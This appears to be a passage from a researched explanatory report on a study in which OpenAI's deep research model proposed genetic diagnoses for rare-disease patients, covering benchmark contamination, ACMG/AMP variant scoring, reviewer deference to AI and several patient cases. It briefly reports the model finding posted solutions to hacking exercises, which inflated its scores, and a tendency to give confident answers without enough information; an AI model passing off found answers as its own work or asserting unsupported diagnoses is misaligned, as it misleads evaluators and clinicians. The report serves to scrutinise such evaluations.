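| 1,000 solved | 810 of 900 | 10 of 100 | 99% |
| 1,000 unsolved | 45 of 50 | 95 of 950 | 32% |

The scoring is equally good in both rows. But among the unsolved cases, two out of three high-scoring answers are wrong. A high score in an unsolved case is therefore a reason to look at that candidate early, but it is only weak evidence that the candidate is correct.

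### How far the results can be trusted

The results on solved cases probably overstate how well the model would do on new patients, partly because the team used these cases to improve the prompt. OpenAI acknowledges that the evaluations "aided in prompt development". If researchers change the prompt until the model does well on a set of cases, its score on that set is partly due to those changes.

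Luck alone can produce some of the improvement. Suppose a team tries five prompts, each with a true accuracy of 85%. On 51 cases, their scores would typically differ from 85% by about five percentage points, and the best of the five would score around 90%. If the team kept that prompt and reported its score, it would overstate the prompt's accuracy by about five points. The five prompts would probably tend to fail on the same cases, which would make the overstatement smaller.

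The usual solution is to set some cases aside, finish the prompt without looking at them, and then test the prompt on them once. OpenAI's account doesn't mention setting cases aside. The effect on the test results may be limited, because a warning about sequencing depth is good advice for any patient and doesn't reveal a particular diagnosis. More specific warnings would be a bigger concern, and Shringarpure described only the one about depth.

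The other problem is that the answers to some solved cases may have been available to the model. Doctors often publish reports on patients with rare diseases, and a search for an exact variant might lead to a report on the same patient. Such a report may also have been in the model's training data if it was published before June 2024. More directly, the variant table in the case packet could already have listed the variant as pathogenic if the laboratory that diagnosed the patient had submitted it to ClinVar.

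OpenAI ran into this problem when it tested deep research on hacking exercises, many of which have solutions online. On the college-level exercises, the model succeeded in 57% of attempts when it could browse the web. After OpenAI removed the attempts in which the model had found hints or solutions, the figure fell to 39%, about the same as without browsing. OpenAI also found that the answers to another benchmark had leaked widely online, so it blocked several websites to keep the test fair.

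Genetic analysts check ClinVar and read case reports as part of their job, so a model that does this well is useful. The team wanted the model to find papers on other patients with the same disease. The result is misleading only when the model finds a page giving the test patient's own diagnosis, because most unsolved patients have no such page. Similarly, a solved case with a ClinVar entry is easier than an unsolved case without one.

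Researchers could check for this by looking for pages about the patient in the list of the model's searches, which OpenAI says the developer version of deep research returns. They could also remove the ClinVar column or use only unpublished cases. Since February 2026, ChatGPT users have been able to restrict deep research to chosen websites, but the team had already done this research by then.

According to public accounts of the study, the solved cases helped shape the prompt. The accounts don't describe a separate test afterward or discuss whether the model found published answers. The full NEJM AI paper may contain more, but it isn't free to read.

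OpenAI doesn't say whether the symptoms in the solved cases were recorded before or after the diagnosis. A doctor who knows the diagnosis may look for and record its typical features, which makes the patient's symptom list match the disease more closely.

It is also hard to tell how much of the success came from the model. Someone at the event asked whether the gains came from reasoning or simply from giving the model the right data. Shringarpure replied that the prepared data had definitely been important, and he didn't remember whether they had tested other models. Separating the contributions of reasoning, searching and data preparation would require testing another model on the same packets, or the same model without web search.

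Every solved case had an answer, but most unsolved cases probably don't have one that the model could find. For those unsolved cases, the best response is that nothing in the data explains the illness. Tests on solved cases can't measure how often the model would give that response when it should.

There was some reason to worry that the model would produce plausible explanations for patients who have no findable diagnosis. OpenAI tested deep research on questions designed to detect social bias, some of which don't contain enough information to answer. Deep research correctly answered "unknown" to 63% of those, compared with 96% for OpenAI's earlier o1 model. The questions have nothing to do with genetics, but the model could have a similar tendency to answer without enough information when diagnosing patients. The team could have tested for this by deleting the responsible variants from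 the solved cases and running them again. OpenAI's account doesn't include such a test, or the number of the model's candidates that experts rejected in the 376 unsolved cases.

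## How experts reviewed and confirmed the model's proposals

The researchers decided in advance what would count as a diagnosis, so they couldn't relax the criteria later to raise the number of diagnoses. According to the abstract in Najeeb's post, experts had to classify the variant as pathogenic or likely pathogenic, a CLIA-certified laboratory had to confirm it, and the family had to receive the result.

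According to OpenAI, at least two members of the research team reviewed each candidate in the model's reports and settled disagreements by consensus. They classified the variant under the ACMG/AMP criteria, the professional rules that clinical laboratories use. If the existing data were inconclusive, the team arranged more testing. For example, genome sequencing confirmed the large deletion that the model had inferred from poor-quality signals in the psychosis case. After a CLIA-certified laboratory confirmed the variant, the patient's clinical team gave the family the result.

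These steps need people with different qualifications. Research geneticists such as Beggs and Brownstein can judge the evidence about a variant, but their research findings are not clinical test results. *Standards and Guidelines for the Interpretation of Sequence Variants* (Richards, Aziz and colleagues, 2015) recommends that a CLIA-approved laboratory do all clinical testing of this kind and that a board-certified molecular geneticist, molecular genetic pathologist or equivalent interpret the results. Physicians make the diagnosis, and a genetic counselor may deliver it, as one from the Manton Center did when she called Kyra Benton. OpenAI doesn't identify the reviewers or say whether its own employees were among them.

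### The five classes

The paper by Richards and colleagues is the original ACMG/AMP guideline. ACMG is the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics, and AMP is the Association for Molecular Pathology. In 2013, ACMG convened a working group with AMP and the College of American Pathologists. The group surveyed laboratories in the United States and Canada, studied the methods of 11 of them, and wrote common rules for sorting variants into five classes: pathogenic, likely pathogenic, uncertain significance, likely benign and benign.

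"Likely" means more than 90% certain. Richards and colleagues admit this figure is arbitrary. A guideline from the International Agency for Research on Cancer used 95%, but the working group thought clinicians and patients would accept a slightly higher chance of error. If all 18 Boston diagnoses rested on variants with exactly a 90% chance of being harmful, about two of them would be wrong. The real number is probably lower, since many variants have a chance well above 90%.

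Richards and colleagues also recommend that a laboratory name the disease and inheritance pattern whenever it calls a variant pathogenic. In the invented case of the six-year-old boy, the nonsense variant in gene B is likely pathogenic for a recessive muscle disease, so his father can carry it and be healthy.

*Is 'likely pathogenic' really 90% likely?* cites a survey in which 62 of 65 laboratories used the five classes, though only 36% applied the evidence criteria exactly as written.

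### The kinds of evidence

The guideline has 28 criteria. Each describes a type of evidence for or against a variant and gives that evidence a strength, from supporting to very strong. The table shows a typical example of each main kind.

| Kind of evidence | Example that points toward disease | Strength | Example that points away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarity in the population | No one in large databases has the variant | Supporting | The variant is too common to cause a rare, severe disease |
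| Predicted effect on the protein | A frameshift in a gene where loss of function causes disease | Very strong | Software predicts no effect |
| Inheritance | The variant is de novo, and testing confirms who the parents are | Strong | Relatives with the same disease don't have the variant |
| Laboratory experiments | A well-established test shows that the protein doesn't work | Strong | The same test shows normal function |
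| Match to the patient | The symptoms point to a disease with one genetic cause | Supporting | A variant in another gene already explains the illness |

A variant's rarity is only weak evidence that it causes disease, because everyone carries many rare variants that do no harm. Rarity counted as moderate evidence in 2015, but laboratories now often treat it as supporting evidence, a weaker grade, as *Automated patch clamp data improve variant classification and penetrance stratification* does.

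A frameshift or nonsense variant can be very strong evidence of a genetic cause because it usually leaves no working protein. Ding Lab's *ACMG guideline*, a summary of the criteria, puts deletions of one or more coding segments in the same category. This evidence counts only if losing the gene's function is known to cause the disease. Some genes cause disease only by producing a harmful protein, so a variant that stops them from producing any protein may be harmless.

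In a laboratory experiment, researchers might make cells produce the altered protein and measure whether it works. Brnich, Abou Tayoun and colleagues (2019) note in *Recommendations for application of the functional evidence PS3/BS3 criterion* that the guideline counts only "well-established" tests as strong evidence. Most very rare variants have never been studied with such a test.

Under these rules, a match between a patient's symptoms and a gene contributes little to the verdict on a variant, since dozens of genes can cause the same seizures or weakness. Yet much of the o3 Deep Research model's work was matching patients' symptoms to published cases. A good match is still an excellent reason to look at a variant.

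### How the evidence adds up

The 2015 guideline listed which combinations of evidence put a variant in each category. *Evaluating predictors of kinase activity of STK11 variants* explains, for example, that a variant is pathogenic if it has one strong, two moderate and two supporting pieces of evidence, and likely pathogenic if it has two moderate and two supporting pieces. Most participants in a 2013 workshop preferred a points system, but the working group rejected it because it thought exact points would imply more precise knowledge than anyone had.

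Sean Tavtigian and colleagues later showed that the recipes fit a standard probability calculation and turned them into points. Supporting evidence is worth 1 point, moderate 2, strong 4 and very strong 8. Evidence that the variant is benign gets negative points. The two recipes above total 10 and 6 points, and each gives the same class as before.

Each point multiplies the odds that the variant causes disease by about 2.08, according to figures in a talk by Laner (2026). Four points multiply the odds by 2.08^4, or 18.7, and eight points by about 350. The calculation starts from a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, so a variant with n points has odds of 2.08^n / 9. At six points the odds are 81/9, or 9 to 1, which is the 90% certainty that "likely" requires.

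The table uses the cutoffs that Mayo Clinic (2026) teaches, and the percentages follow from the formula.

| Points | Class | Chance that the variant causes disease |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | Pathogenic | Over 99% |
| 6 to 9 | Likely pathogenic | 90 to 99% |
| 0 to 5 | Uncertain significance | 10 to 81% |
| -1 to -5 | Likely benign | 0.3 to 5% |
| -6 or less | Benign | Under 0.2% |

The "uncertain" class is very wide. It includes variants that are probably harmless and others that are probably the answer.

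Points and recipes usually give a variant the same class. *Assessing Allele Frequency Information* applied points to 6,606 variants, and 299 of them (4.5%) changed class, including 43 that went from pathogenic to uncertain.

Version 4.0 of the guideline, now in preparation, makes points the official method for classifying variants. The organizations behind the original guideline are writing it with ClinGen, a program that gathers evidence on genes and variants. *Piloting the Forthcoming ACMG/AMP/CAP/ClinGen Standards for Sequence Variant Classification* (Biesecker, Harrison and colleagues) describes trials of the draft in clinical laboratories. ClinGen's *SVCv4 Pilot Calculator* is still labeled as not for clinical use, and ClinGen's *All v4 Pilot Calculator UI News* (2026) lists changes to its calculations as late as July. The public accounts don't specify which version the Boston team used,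 but it did its research in 2025, so it presumably used the 2015 rules, perhaps with later refinements.

### A worked example

A hypothetical four-year-old girl has severe epilepsy. Her variant table contains a frameshift in gene A, and losing one copy of that gene is known to cause severe epilepsy. About half of her 42 reads show the variant, and none of the reads from her parents do. The sequence data also confirm that they are her biological parents.

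The middle column below shows the scores for this case. The last column shows what the scores would be if all known patients with a gene A disease had missense variants that make the protein overactive, and nobody had shown that losing a copy of the gene does harm.

| Evidence | Loss of function causes disease | Loss of function is not a known cause |
|---|---|---|
| Frameshift variant | 8 | 0 |
| De novo, parents confirmed | 4 | 4 |
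| Absent from population databases | 1 | 1 |
| Epilepsy, which many genes can cause | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 13 | 5 |
| Class | Pathogenic | Uncertain significance |

The girl, her symptoms and her DNA are the same in both columns. The only difference is what researchers know about the gene.

The formula still gives the five-point variant an 81% chance of causing disease, which looks too high for a variant with no known way of causing it. Four points for being de novo is generous here, because everyone has some de novo variants. The draft revision treats variants of this kind more cautiously. In the trial by Biesecker and colleagues, one test case was a frameshift in a gene where loss of function is not the cause of disease. The organizers expected it to score half a point, and all 30 classifications put it at the low end of "uncertain".

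With five points, the girl's case would not count as a diagnosis under the study's definition. One more point would make the variant likely pathogenic, so the team could look for more evidence, such as another patient with the same variant or a laboratory experiment on the protein.

### Why two people reviewed each candidate

Trained reviewers often classify the same variant differently. In *Performance of ACMG/AMP variant interpretation guidelines among nine laboratories*, Amendola (2016) reported that when the laboratories compared their classifications of 97 variants, those that had reviewed the same variant fully agreed only 34% of the time. Amendola concluded that laboratories could resolve most of these differences by sharing data and discussing them, which supports the Boston team's use of consensus.

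Agreement was much higher in the trial of the draft revision. The trial covered 30 variants, with an average of 26 classifications each. For 28 of the variants, over 90% of the classifications agreed on the broad result (harmful, uncertain or harmless). But this measure is easier to meet than full agreement, and the organizers gave everyone the same evidence, whereas reviewers normally have to find it themselves.

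Participants disagreed about one deletion even though they had identical evidence. Sixteen classified it as likely pathogenic and 10 as uncertain. Two reviewers picked at random from that group would disagree about half the time on whether the variant could support a diagnosis.

A second reviewer helps most when both reviewers form a view before they talk. OpenAI doesn't say whether the Boston reviewers did this, or how often they disagreed. They presumably read the same report from the model, so a convincing mistake in it could have misled both.

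### Which errors each step can catch

| Error | Who can catch it | What would miss it |
|---|---|---|
| False sequencing call | Reviewers who check read depth, and the CLIA-certified laboratory | A search of the literature |
| Invented or misread citation | Reviewers who open the cited paper | The laboratory's test for the variant |
| Real variant that doesn't explain the illness | Reviewers and clinicians who compare the disease with the patient | The laboratory's test for the variant |
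| Correct gene missing from the model's report | Nobody who reviews only the report | Every later step |

The laboratory's check is most reliable at catching false sequencing calls, because a new test should show whether the child has the variant. But testing the child alone won't reveal that a supposedly de novo variant came from a parent whose sequencing had too few reads to detect it. To catch that error, the laboratory has to test the parents too. OpenAI doesn't say which relatives the laboratories tested.

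Reviewers can detect an invented citation by looking for the paper, but checking whether a real paper supports the model's claim takes longer because they have to read it. OpenAI recommends reference checks for future studies but doesn't say whether the Boston reviewers opened every source. Accurate citations can also mislead reviewers. Richards and colleagues warn that databases contain misclassified variants, including errors from peer-reviewed papers. Several papers may also describe the same patient, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

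At OpenAI's event, Beggs gave an example of a real variant that didn't explain a patient's illness. His team had sequenced a sick child's DNA and found a variant, inherited from the mother, that raises the risk of breast cancer. The mother's own mother, sister and aunt had all had breast cancer, but the family hadn't known the cause was genetic, so the finding was valuable to them.

Read literally, the study's three conditions would let a finding like this count as a diagnosis, because a laboratory can confirm the variant and a clinician can return the result. *The genomic landscape of rare disorders in the Middle East* was more explicit, counting a pathogenic or likely pathogenic variant as diagnostic only if the patient's symptoms, the way the gene causes disease and the inheritance pattern were all consistent. The Boston reviewers almost certainly applied a similar test, since the model's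 task was to explain each patient's illness, but the published definition leaves this to their judgment.

None of these steps can recover a correct gene that the model left out. *LA-MARRVEL* reports that language models tend to favor well-studied genes and that the order of a list of genes can change their answers. A reviewer who sees only the model's few candidates cannot detect either problem. The procedure is therefore much better at preventing false diagnoses than missed ones.

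### Whether reviewers trusted the model too much

The main worry is that the reviewers may have accepted the model's arguments too easily. They could see its confidence scores, and OpenAI lists this as a limitation. The scores were informative on solved cases, but a high score is much weaker evidence that an answer is right when most answers are wrong.

Research on physicians gives some reason for concern. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) recruited physicians through an online survey platform and asked them to treat patients with an invented disease called Lyndsay syndrome. Each physician saw 60 fictional patients one at a time. An AI had supposedly labeled 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other 30 as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient had recovered.

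The labels were meaningless, and recovery rates did not depend on them. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Less sensitive" patients | Correct rating |
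|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug: share treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Working drug: average rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug: share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: average rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians followed the labels and, on average, still believed them after 60 patients. For the working drug, their ratings for the "less sensitive" group were almost exactly right, but their ratings for the other group were wrong. The results for the useless drug are more troubling, because the physicians thought it worked too. On average they gave it to about 35 of the 60 patients, so they had a fair chance to see that recovery was equally common with and without it. In the first experiment, the physicians' attitudes toward AI and how reliable they thought this AI was had no detectable effect on how often they gave the drug.

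The experiments don't show that physicians trust an AI more than another source, because no comparison group received the same labels from a human expert. In an earlier version by the same researchers, members of the public made similar mistakes with labels that the researchers hadn't attributed to an AI. The problem may be that people find it hard to abandon any classification they are given. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the labels may have been reasonable, since the physicians knew nothing else about the disease or the patients.

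The Boston reviewers were in a better position because they had the variant table, the literature and a colleague to argue with, and the model gave reasons they could check. But Aranzazu Vinas told Spichak that AI errors may be especially hard to detect in rare disease, where evidence is poor and uncertainty is high.

A study of skin diagnosis by Orson Xu and colleagues, published in Nature Medicine in August 2026, is closer to the Boston task because the AI explained its answers. It had nearly 800 participants, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. Wrong answers from the AI reduced laypeople's accuracy by 14.6% on their own and by 21.1% when they came with explanations, according to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026). Primary care physicians' accuracy stayed steady even when the AI gave bad advice with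 a convincing explanation. But physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its answer before forming their own, particularly when it came with an explanation.

The Boston workflow used that riskier order because the model was meant to propose candidates for experts to judge. Deference to the model would matter most for a variant close to a cutoff. Suppose the imaginary girl's frameshift has five points, and the reviewers decide after reading the model's report that her symptoms point unusually clearly to gene A. They add one supporting point, which makes the variant likely pathogenic. The laboratory then confirms that she has the variant, and the case counts as a diagnosis even if the reviewers were wrong about her symptoms.

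The laboratory could also guard against this kind of mistake by having its own specialist classify the variant without seeing the model's report. Clinical laboratories normally classify the variants they report. OpenAI says only that a CLIA-certified laboratory confirmed each finding, so it isn't clear how much independent judgment the laboratory used.

The evidence that deference wasn't the cause is stronger for seven of the 18 patients, the rediscoveries, because people outside the research team had already diagnosed them. The other 11 diagnoses depend more on the reviewers' judgment. A future study could measure deference by hiding the confidence scores, adding some deliberately wrong candidates, and counting how many of those the reviewers accept.

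## Cases in which the model found an explanation

Some of the 18 diagnoses were simple. Brownstein said at OpenAI's event that a newly discovered link between a gene and a disease could make the answer "plain as day".

No public account covers all 18 patients. OpenAI describes six cases in which the model did something less routine. It presumably chose them because they are impressive, so they aren't typical of the 376.

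| What the model proposed | Patient's group | One of the 18 diagnoses? |
|---|---|---|
| 22q11.2 deletion | Early psychosis | Very likely |
| HSPB8 frameshift | Neuromuscular | Yes |
| LAMA2 and FOXP1 variants | Not public | Not public |
| TTN and SRPK3 variants | Not public | Not public |
| CDK13 variant | Neuromuscular | Not public |
| S1PR1 deletion | Neurodevelopmental | No |

### A missing stretch of chromosome 22

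One child with early psychosis also had heart, immune and developmental problems. The variant table listed no large deletion, but it contained a run of low-quality entries on chromosome 22. The model connected these entries with the child's symptoms and proposed a 22q11.2 deletion, which causes DiGeorge syndrome.

22q11.2 is a position on the long arm of chromosome 22. The usual deletion removes about 3 million bases, containing several dozen genes, from one of a person's two copies of the chromosome. Long, nearly identical sequences lie on either side of this stretch. When an egg or sperm forms, these sequences sometimes misalign and the DNA between them is lost. Most cases arise this way and are de novo, meaning that neither parent has the deletion.

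The deletion occurs in roughly one in 4,000 births, and its effects vary widely. Many children have a heart defect. The thymus, where the immune system's T cells mature, is often small or absent, which weakens defenses against infection. Learning difficulties are common, and about a quarter of people with the deletion develop schizophrenia or a similar illness, usually by early adulthood. Each problem has many possible causes, but the combination strongly suggests a 22q11.2 deletion.

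Sequencing software identifies the DNA letters at each position and gives each result, or "call", a confidence score. A child whose deletion removes one copy of a region has half the usual DNA there, so the machine produces about half as many reads. OpenAI doesn't explain why the calls in the low-quality entries scored poorly, but the smaller number of reads is the most likely reason.

If every read at a position shows the same variant, either both of the child's copies carry it, or only one does and all the reads happen to come from that copy. When only one copy carries the variant, the chance that every read comes from it is (1/2)^16, or about 1 in 65,000, with 16 reads, and 1 in 256 with eight. Software that tolerates an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would accept the call that both copies carry the variant if it were based on 16 reads, but mark it as poor if it were based on eight.

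The parents' data can add another clue. If the child is missing the father's copy of the region and has inherited a rare variant there from the mother, the software, which assumes that everyone has two copies, reports the variant on both. That looks impossible, because the father doesn't carry it. A single row like this is probably a sequencing error, but many side by side suggest a deletion.

Analysts normally discard low-quality rows early, and this kind of evidence is lost with them. They have good reason to, because a run of poor calls usually has a more ordinary explanation, such as a region that the laboratory's method captures badly. In this case, the symptoms made the deletion a strong candidate. If every patient with the deletion had such a run, and so did one in 50 patients without it, finding the run would raise a randomly chosen child's chance of having the deletion from 1 in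 4,000 to about 1 in 80. For a child whose symptoms had already put the chance at one in four, the run would raise it to 94%.

The team confirmed the deletion with genome sequencing. A drop in sequencing depth by half across 3 million neighboring bases, with normal depth on either side, is unlikely to be noise.

This child was very likely one of the two psychosis patients, out of 15, who received a diagnosis, though OpenAI doesn't say outright that the case is among the 18. It is odd that nobody had found the deletion earlier. A chromosomal microarray, the test for missing or extra DNA that Boston Children's used on the children who died suddenly, detects it easily, and doctors often order one for a child with this mix of problems. OpenAI doesn't say whether this child had one, so the model may have found a deletion that a microarray would have found if someone had ordered it.

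### Kyra Benton's diagnosis

Benton's illness progressed quickly after her mother noticed the change in her karate stances. By 13 she depended on a ventilator and used a wheelchair, though her condition has since plateaued. NBC News reports that she also developed severe heart problems and had a tracheotomy, an operation that makes an opening in the windpipe for breathing.

In her variant table, the model found a frameshift in the gene HSPB8. The team concluded that she had a form of myofibrillar myopathy, in which the contracting fibers inside muscle cells break down and abnormal clumps of protein build up. Hers was one of the four diagnoses in the neuromuscular group.

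Published accounts differ on her age at the time. OpenAI says the genetic counselor called about a week before her 28th birthday. In a reformatted copy of the NBC News story, Benton says the call came "last summer", about a week before her 20th. A same-day iHeart report, *Doctors Used AI To Diagnose 18 Kids With Rare Diseases* (2026), has the same quotation, so the error may have been in NBC's original story.

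Benton was almost certainly 27, about to turn 28. Anthony, who interviewed her for ABC News, gave her age as 28 in June 2026, which fits a 28th birthday in the summer of 2025. The NBC story also supports the higher age. Benton recalls the counselor saying that it had been "about 15 years". Fifteen years before a 20th birthday she would have been five, but her symptoms began when she was nine. Fifteen years before a 28th birthday she was about 13, the age at which she had the tracheotomy. The most likely explanation is that somebody misheard "28th" as "20th".

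Her age also helps explain why doctors couldn't identify the disease. If she turned 28 in 2025, her symptoms began around 2006 and she needed a ventilator by about 2011. Researchers linked HSPB8 to disease in 2004, but only to nerve disorders. They first described the muscle disease in 2016, in two families, according to *The Spectrum of Small Heat Shock Protein B8 (HSPB8)-Associated Neuromuscular Disorders* (Rashed, Nath and Milone, 2025). No specialist who saw Benton when she was a child could have known of it. The date a laboratory first sequenced her DNA and the number of times analysts reviewed it after 2016 aren't public.

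The disease has no cure. Anthony cites CureMFM13, a charity named after the HSPB8 form of the disease (myofibrillar myopathy type 13), which counts only 60 published cases. "At the very least it's nice to have a name," Benton told him, adding that the diagnosis had brought closure and contact with other people who have the disease.

### How HSPB8 frameshifts damage muscle

Muscle contraction puts proteins under constant mechanical strain, so muscle cells have to keep clearing away damaged ones. The HSPB8 gene encodes a chaperone, a protein that handles other proteins that have lost their shape. The HSPB8 chaperone works in a group held together by a protein called BAG3. It and another chaperone recognize a damaged protein, which the other chaperone may refold. If refolding fails, an enzyme attaches chemical tags to the damaged protein, and a protein called p62 links it to a compartment that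 carries it away to be broken down. This process is especially important at the Z-disks, the structures that anchor the contracting filaments.

Most frameshifts leave a gene without a working protein because the cell soon reaches a false stop signal and often destroys the faulty instructions. The HSPB8 frameshifts that cause muscle disease lie near the end of the gene, so the cell makes most of the protein correctly. It then misreads the last part, misses the normal stop signal and continues to a later one, which gives the protein an abnormal tail.

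*Novel HSPB8 mutations in severe early-onset myopathy* (Tedesco, Peric and colleagues, 2025) describes a Serbian man with a variant of this kind. One missing DNA letter changed every amino acid from position 188 onward and lengthened the protein from the normal 196 amino acids to 245.

Experiments on cells suggest that the tail makes the protein toxic. *HSPB8 frameshift mutant aggregates weaken chaperone-assisted selective autophagy in neuromyopathies* reports that the proteins made by four frameshift variants dissolved poorly and formed clumps. These proteins still bound their usual partners, so they pulled those partners and p62 into the clumps. Tedesco and colleagues tested one of their three new variants and found that it also trapped normal HSPB8, while tagged waste built up in the cell. This would explain why one damaged copy of the gene is enough to cause disease, since its product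 also disables the protein made from the healthy copy.

Some evidence supports a different explanation, that patients have too little HSPB8. *Dominantly inherited muscle disorders* reports that muscle from patients with two of the frameshifts contained 40 to 60% less HSPB8 than normal, with no sign of the longer protein. But mice with no HSPB8 develop neither the muscle disease nor the nerve disease, which is hard to reconcile with a simple shortage. The longer protein may also have been present in the patients' muscle but escaped detection because it dissolves poorly.

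The explanation that the altered protein is toxic looks stronger, and Rashed and colleagues favor it. Its main weakness is that the experiments used cells engineered to produce the protein, which may clump more readily in those cells than in a patient's muscle.

Which treatments are worth pursuing depends on how the mutation causes disease. A therapy could silence the faulty copy of the gene if the altered protein is toxic, but patients need more HSPB8 if the problem is a shortage. Researchers are investigating both approaches. *Characterization of the frameshift c.515dupC knock-in mouse model of HSPB8-associated myopathy (MFM13)* (Shmara, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) describes breeding mice with a common HSPB8 frameshift and using them to evaluate trehalose, a sugar that may help cells clear protein waste.

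### Why Benton's case was hard to match

Even after 2016, an analyst could have dismissed HSPB8 because Benton's illness didn't match the standard description of the disease. NIH, the US medical research agency, describes slow weakening that starts in the lower legs and spares the heart and breathing muscles. The Muscular Dystrophy Association's guide, *Myofibrillar myopathies (MFM)*, gives the usual onset as between the ages of 10 and 30. More recent papers describe a wider range.

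| | Onset | Breathing | Heart |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH description | Not specified | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Review by Rashed and colleagues | Usually adolescence to mid-adulthood, youngest patient 6 | Normal to severe failure | Rarely affected |
| Three patients of Tedesco and colleagues | Childhood to before 20 | Impaired in all three | Severe disease in two |
| Benton | 9 | On a ventilator by 13 | Severe problems |

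Benton's case is still unusual for how fast it progressed. She needed mechanical ventilation after about four years of illness, whereas patients in one family that Rashed and colleagues discuss needed it after about 10 to 40. OpenAI lists an HSPB8 variant, presumably hers, among its examples of possible phenotype expansion, in which a known genetic disease causes a wider range of symptoms than doctors had realized.

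The length of the abnormal tail may partly explain the variation. All three variants that Tedesco and colleagues describe produce a protein about 49 amino acids too long. The standard notation for the variant in the patient who fell ill at six implies the same excess, while several of the other known frameshifts add fewer than 20. Longer tails may therefore be linked to earlier onset, but four variants are too few to establish this. Benton's exact variant isn't public, so it isn't possible to check whether she fits the pattern.

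The review by Rashed and colleagues came out in March 2025, and the paper by Tedesco and colleagues in June. Both are too recent to be part of the model's built-in knowledge, so it could have used them only if the team ran Benton's case after they were published and the model found them online. OpenAI doesn't list the sources in the model's report on her.

Her variant also needed careful classification. Laboratories assign very strong evidence to many frameshifts, but that evidence applies only when losing the gene's function causes the disease. Tedesco and colleagues assigned it to all three of their variants, even though their own experiments suggest that the variants produce a harmful protein. The Boston reviewers' scoring isn't public, but they could have reached the same classification from other evidence, such as similar variants in other patients.

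### Two diseases in one patient

Although prompted to find a single-gene cause, the model sometimes proposed two genes when one didn't explain all of a patient's problems. For one patient with both muscle and neurodevelopmental problems, it pointed to variants in LAMA2 and FOXP1, which cause different diseases.

LAMA2 carries the instructions for part of the protein layer that surrounds and supports each muscle fiber. Damage to both copies causes a muscular dystrophy that usually begins at or soon after birth. FOXP1 controls the activity of other genes during brain development, and damage to one copy causes intellectual disability and speech problems. A person with both conditions has two separate diseases, neither of which causes the other.

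Jennifer Posey and colleagues reported in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2017 that about 5% of 2,076 patients diagnosed by exome sequencing had more than one genetic disease. LAMA2 disease sometimes causes seizures and visible changes in the brain, so a doctor who had found only the LAMA2 variants might have thought they also caused the patient's developmental problems.

OpenAI says the two genes together "helped account for" the patient's features, which is weaker than saying they explained the illness. OpenAI doesn't say whether both copies of LAMA2 were damaged, what testing followed, or whether the case became one of the 18 diagnoses.

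### One disease that needs two genes

For another patient, the model proposed variants in TTN and SRPK3, two genes that together contribute to a single disease. Geneticists call this digenic inheritance, and well-supported examples are rare.

Ana Töpf and colleagues established the disorder in Nature Genetics in 2024. TTN carries the instructions for titin, a giant protein that works like a spring inside muscle. SRPK3, on the X chromosome, carries the instructions for an enzyme active mainly in muscle. The researchers found that damaging SRPK3 variants caused a progressive muscle disease that began early in life, but only in people who also had a damaging variant in one copy of TTN. None of the 76,702 healthy men they checked had damaging variants in both genes. They also bred zebrafish with both defects, and the fish developed disorganized muscle fibers.

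An analyst who reviews one gene at a time would probably reject both variants. Roughly 1% of people have a variant that cuts titin short, and most of them have no muscle disease, so a single damaged copy of TTN is an unlikely explanation for muscle weakness. A damaged SRPK3 gene alone is not enough to cause it either. The explanation is convincing only to someone who considers both variants together and knows about the 2024 paper.

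Whether a patient has two diseases or one digenic disease affects what a genetic counselor would tell the family. The table shows typical patterns and assumes that the parents are healthy carriers where necessary.

| | LAMA2 with FOXP1 | TTN with SRPK3 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of damage to one gene alone | That gene's own disease | Not this muscle disease |
| Effect of damage to both genes | Two diseases | One disease |
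| Usual source of the variants | LAMA2 from both parents, FOXP1 de novo | SRPK3 from the mother, TTN from either parent |
| Risk to a later brother | 25% for the LAMA2 disease, very low for the FOXP1 disease | 25%, because he must inherit both variants |

The 25% figures are equal by coincidence. Brothers and sisters both have a 25% risk of the LAMA2 disease, which is usual for a recessive disease. A brother's 25% risk of the digenic disease combines a one in two chance of inheriting the SRPK3 variant with a separate one in two chance of inheriting the TTN variant. A sister's risk of the digenic disease is much lower because she also gets an X chromosome from her father.

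Considering genes in pairs also creates many more chances for a false explanation. A variant table covering 500 genes contains 124,750 possible pairs, and some will seem to fit the patient by chance. This is much less of a concern for TTN and SRPK3, because the model applied a combination already known from the work by Töpf and colleagues. OpenAI calls the explanation "previously unrecognized", which probably means that nobody had recognized it in this patient. The company gives no details of follow-up tests and doesn't say whether the case is one of the 18.

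### An unusual CDK13 case

The model also flagged a damaging variant in CDK13 in a patient from the neuromuscular group. Doctors associate this gene mainly with a developmental disorder that causes intellectual disability, distinctive facial features and, often, a heart defect. The patient's illness didn't match that description well, and OpenAI suggests that the disorder may be broader than doctors had thought.

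A poor match can also mean the variant is harmless, or that it causes only some of the symptoms and a second gene causes the rest. The most direct way to settle this is to find other people with damaging CDK13 variants and similar muscle problems. OpenAI says more cases and laboratory work are needed.

### A hypothesis about vitiligo

Brownstein discusses the most speculative case with the most enthusiasm. The patient with vitiligo also had high blood pressure in the lungs and a heart defect called transposition of the great vessels, in which the two main arteries leaving the heart are swapped. The model proposed a variant in S1PR1, a gene with no established link to the patient's condition. Brownstein said at the event that her first reaction was to reject the suggestion.

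The S1PR1 gene carries the instructions for a receptor, a protein on the cell surface that responds to a fatty signaling molecule called sphingosine-1-phosphate (S1P). The patient's variant deletes 11 of the receptor's 382 amino acids. Because the deletion removes exactly 33 DNA letters, three for each amino acid, the cell reads the rest of the gene normally and could still make a receptor with a piece missing.

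Vitiligo occurs when the immune system's T cells attack the cells that make skin pigment. The model's explanation was that the altered receptor could contribute in two ways, by reducing pigment production and by helping immune cells persist in the skin. The papers the model cited aren't public, but earlier research gives some support to both ideas.

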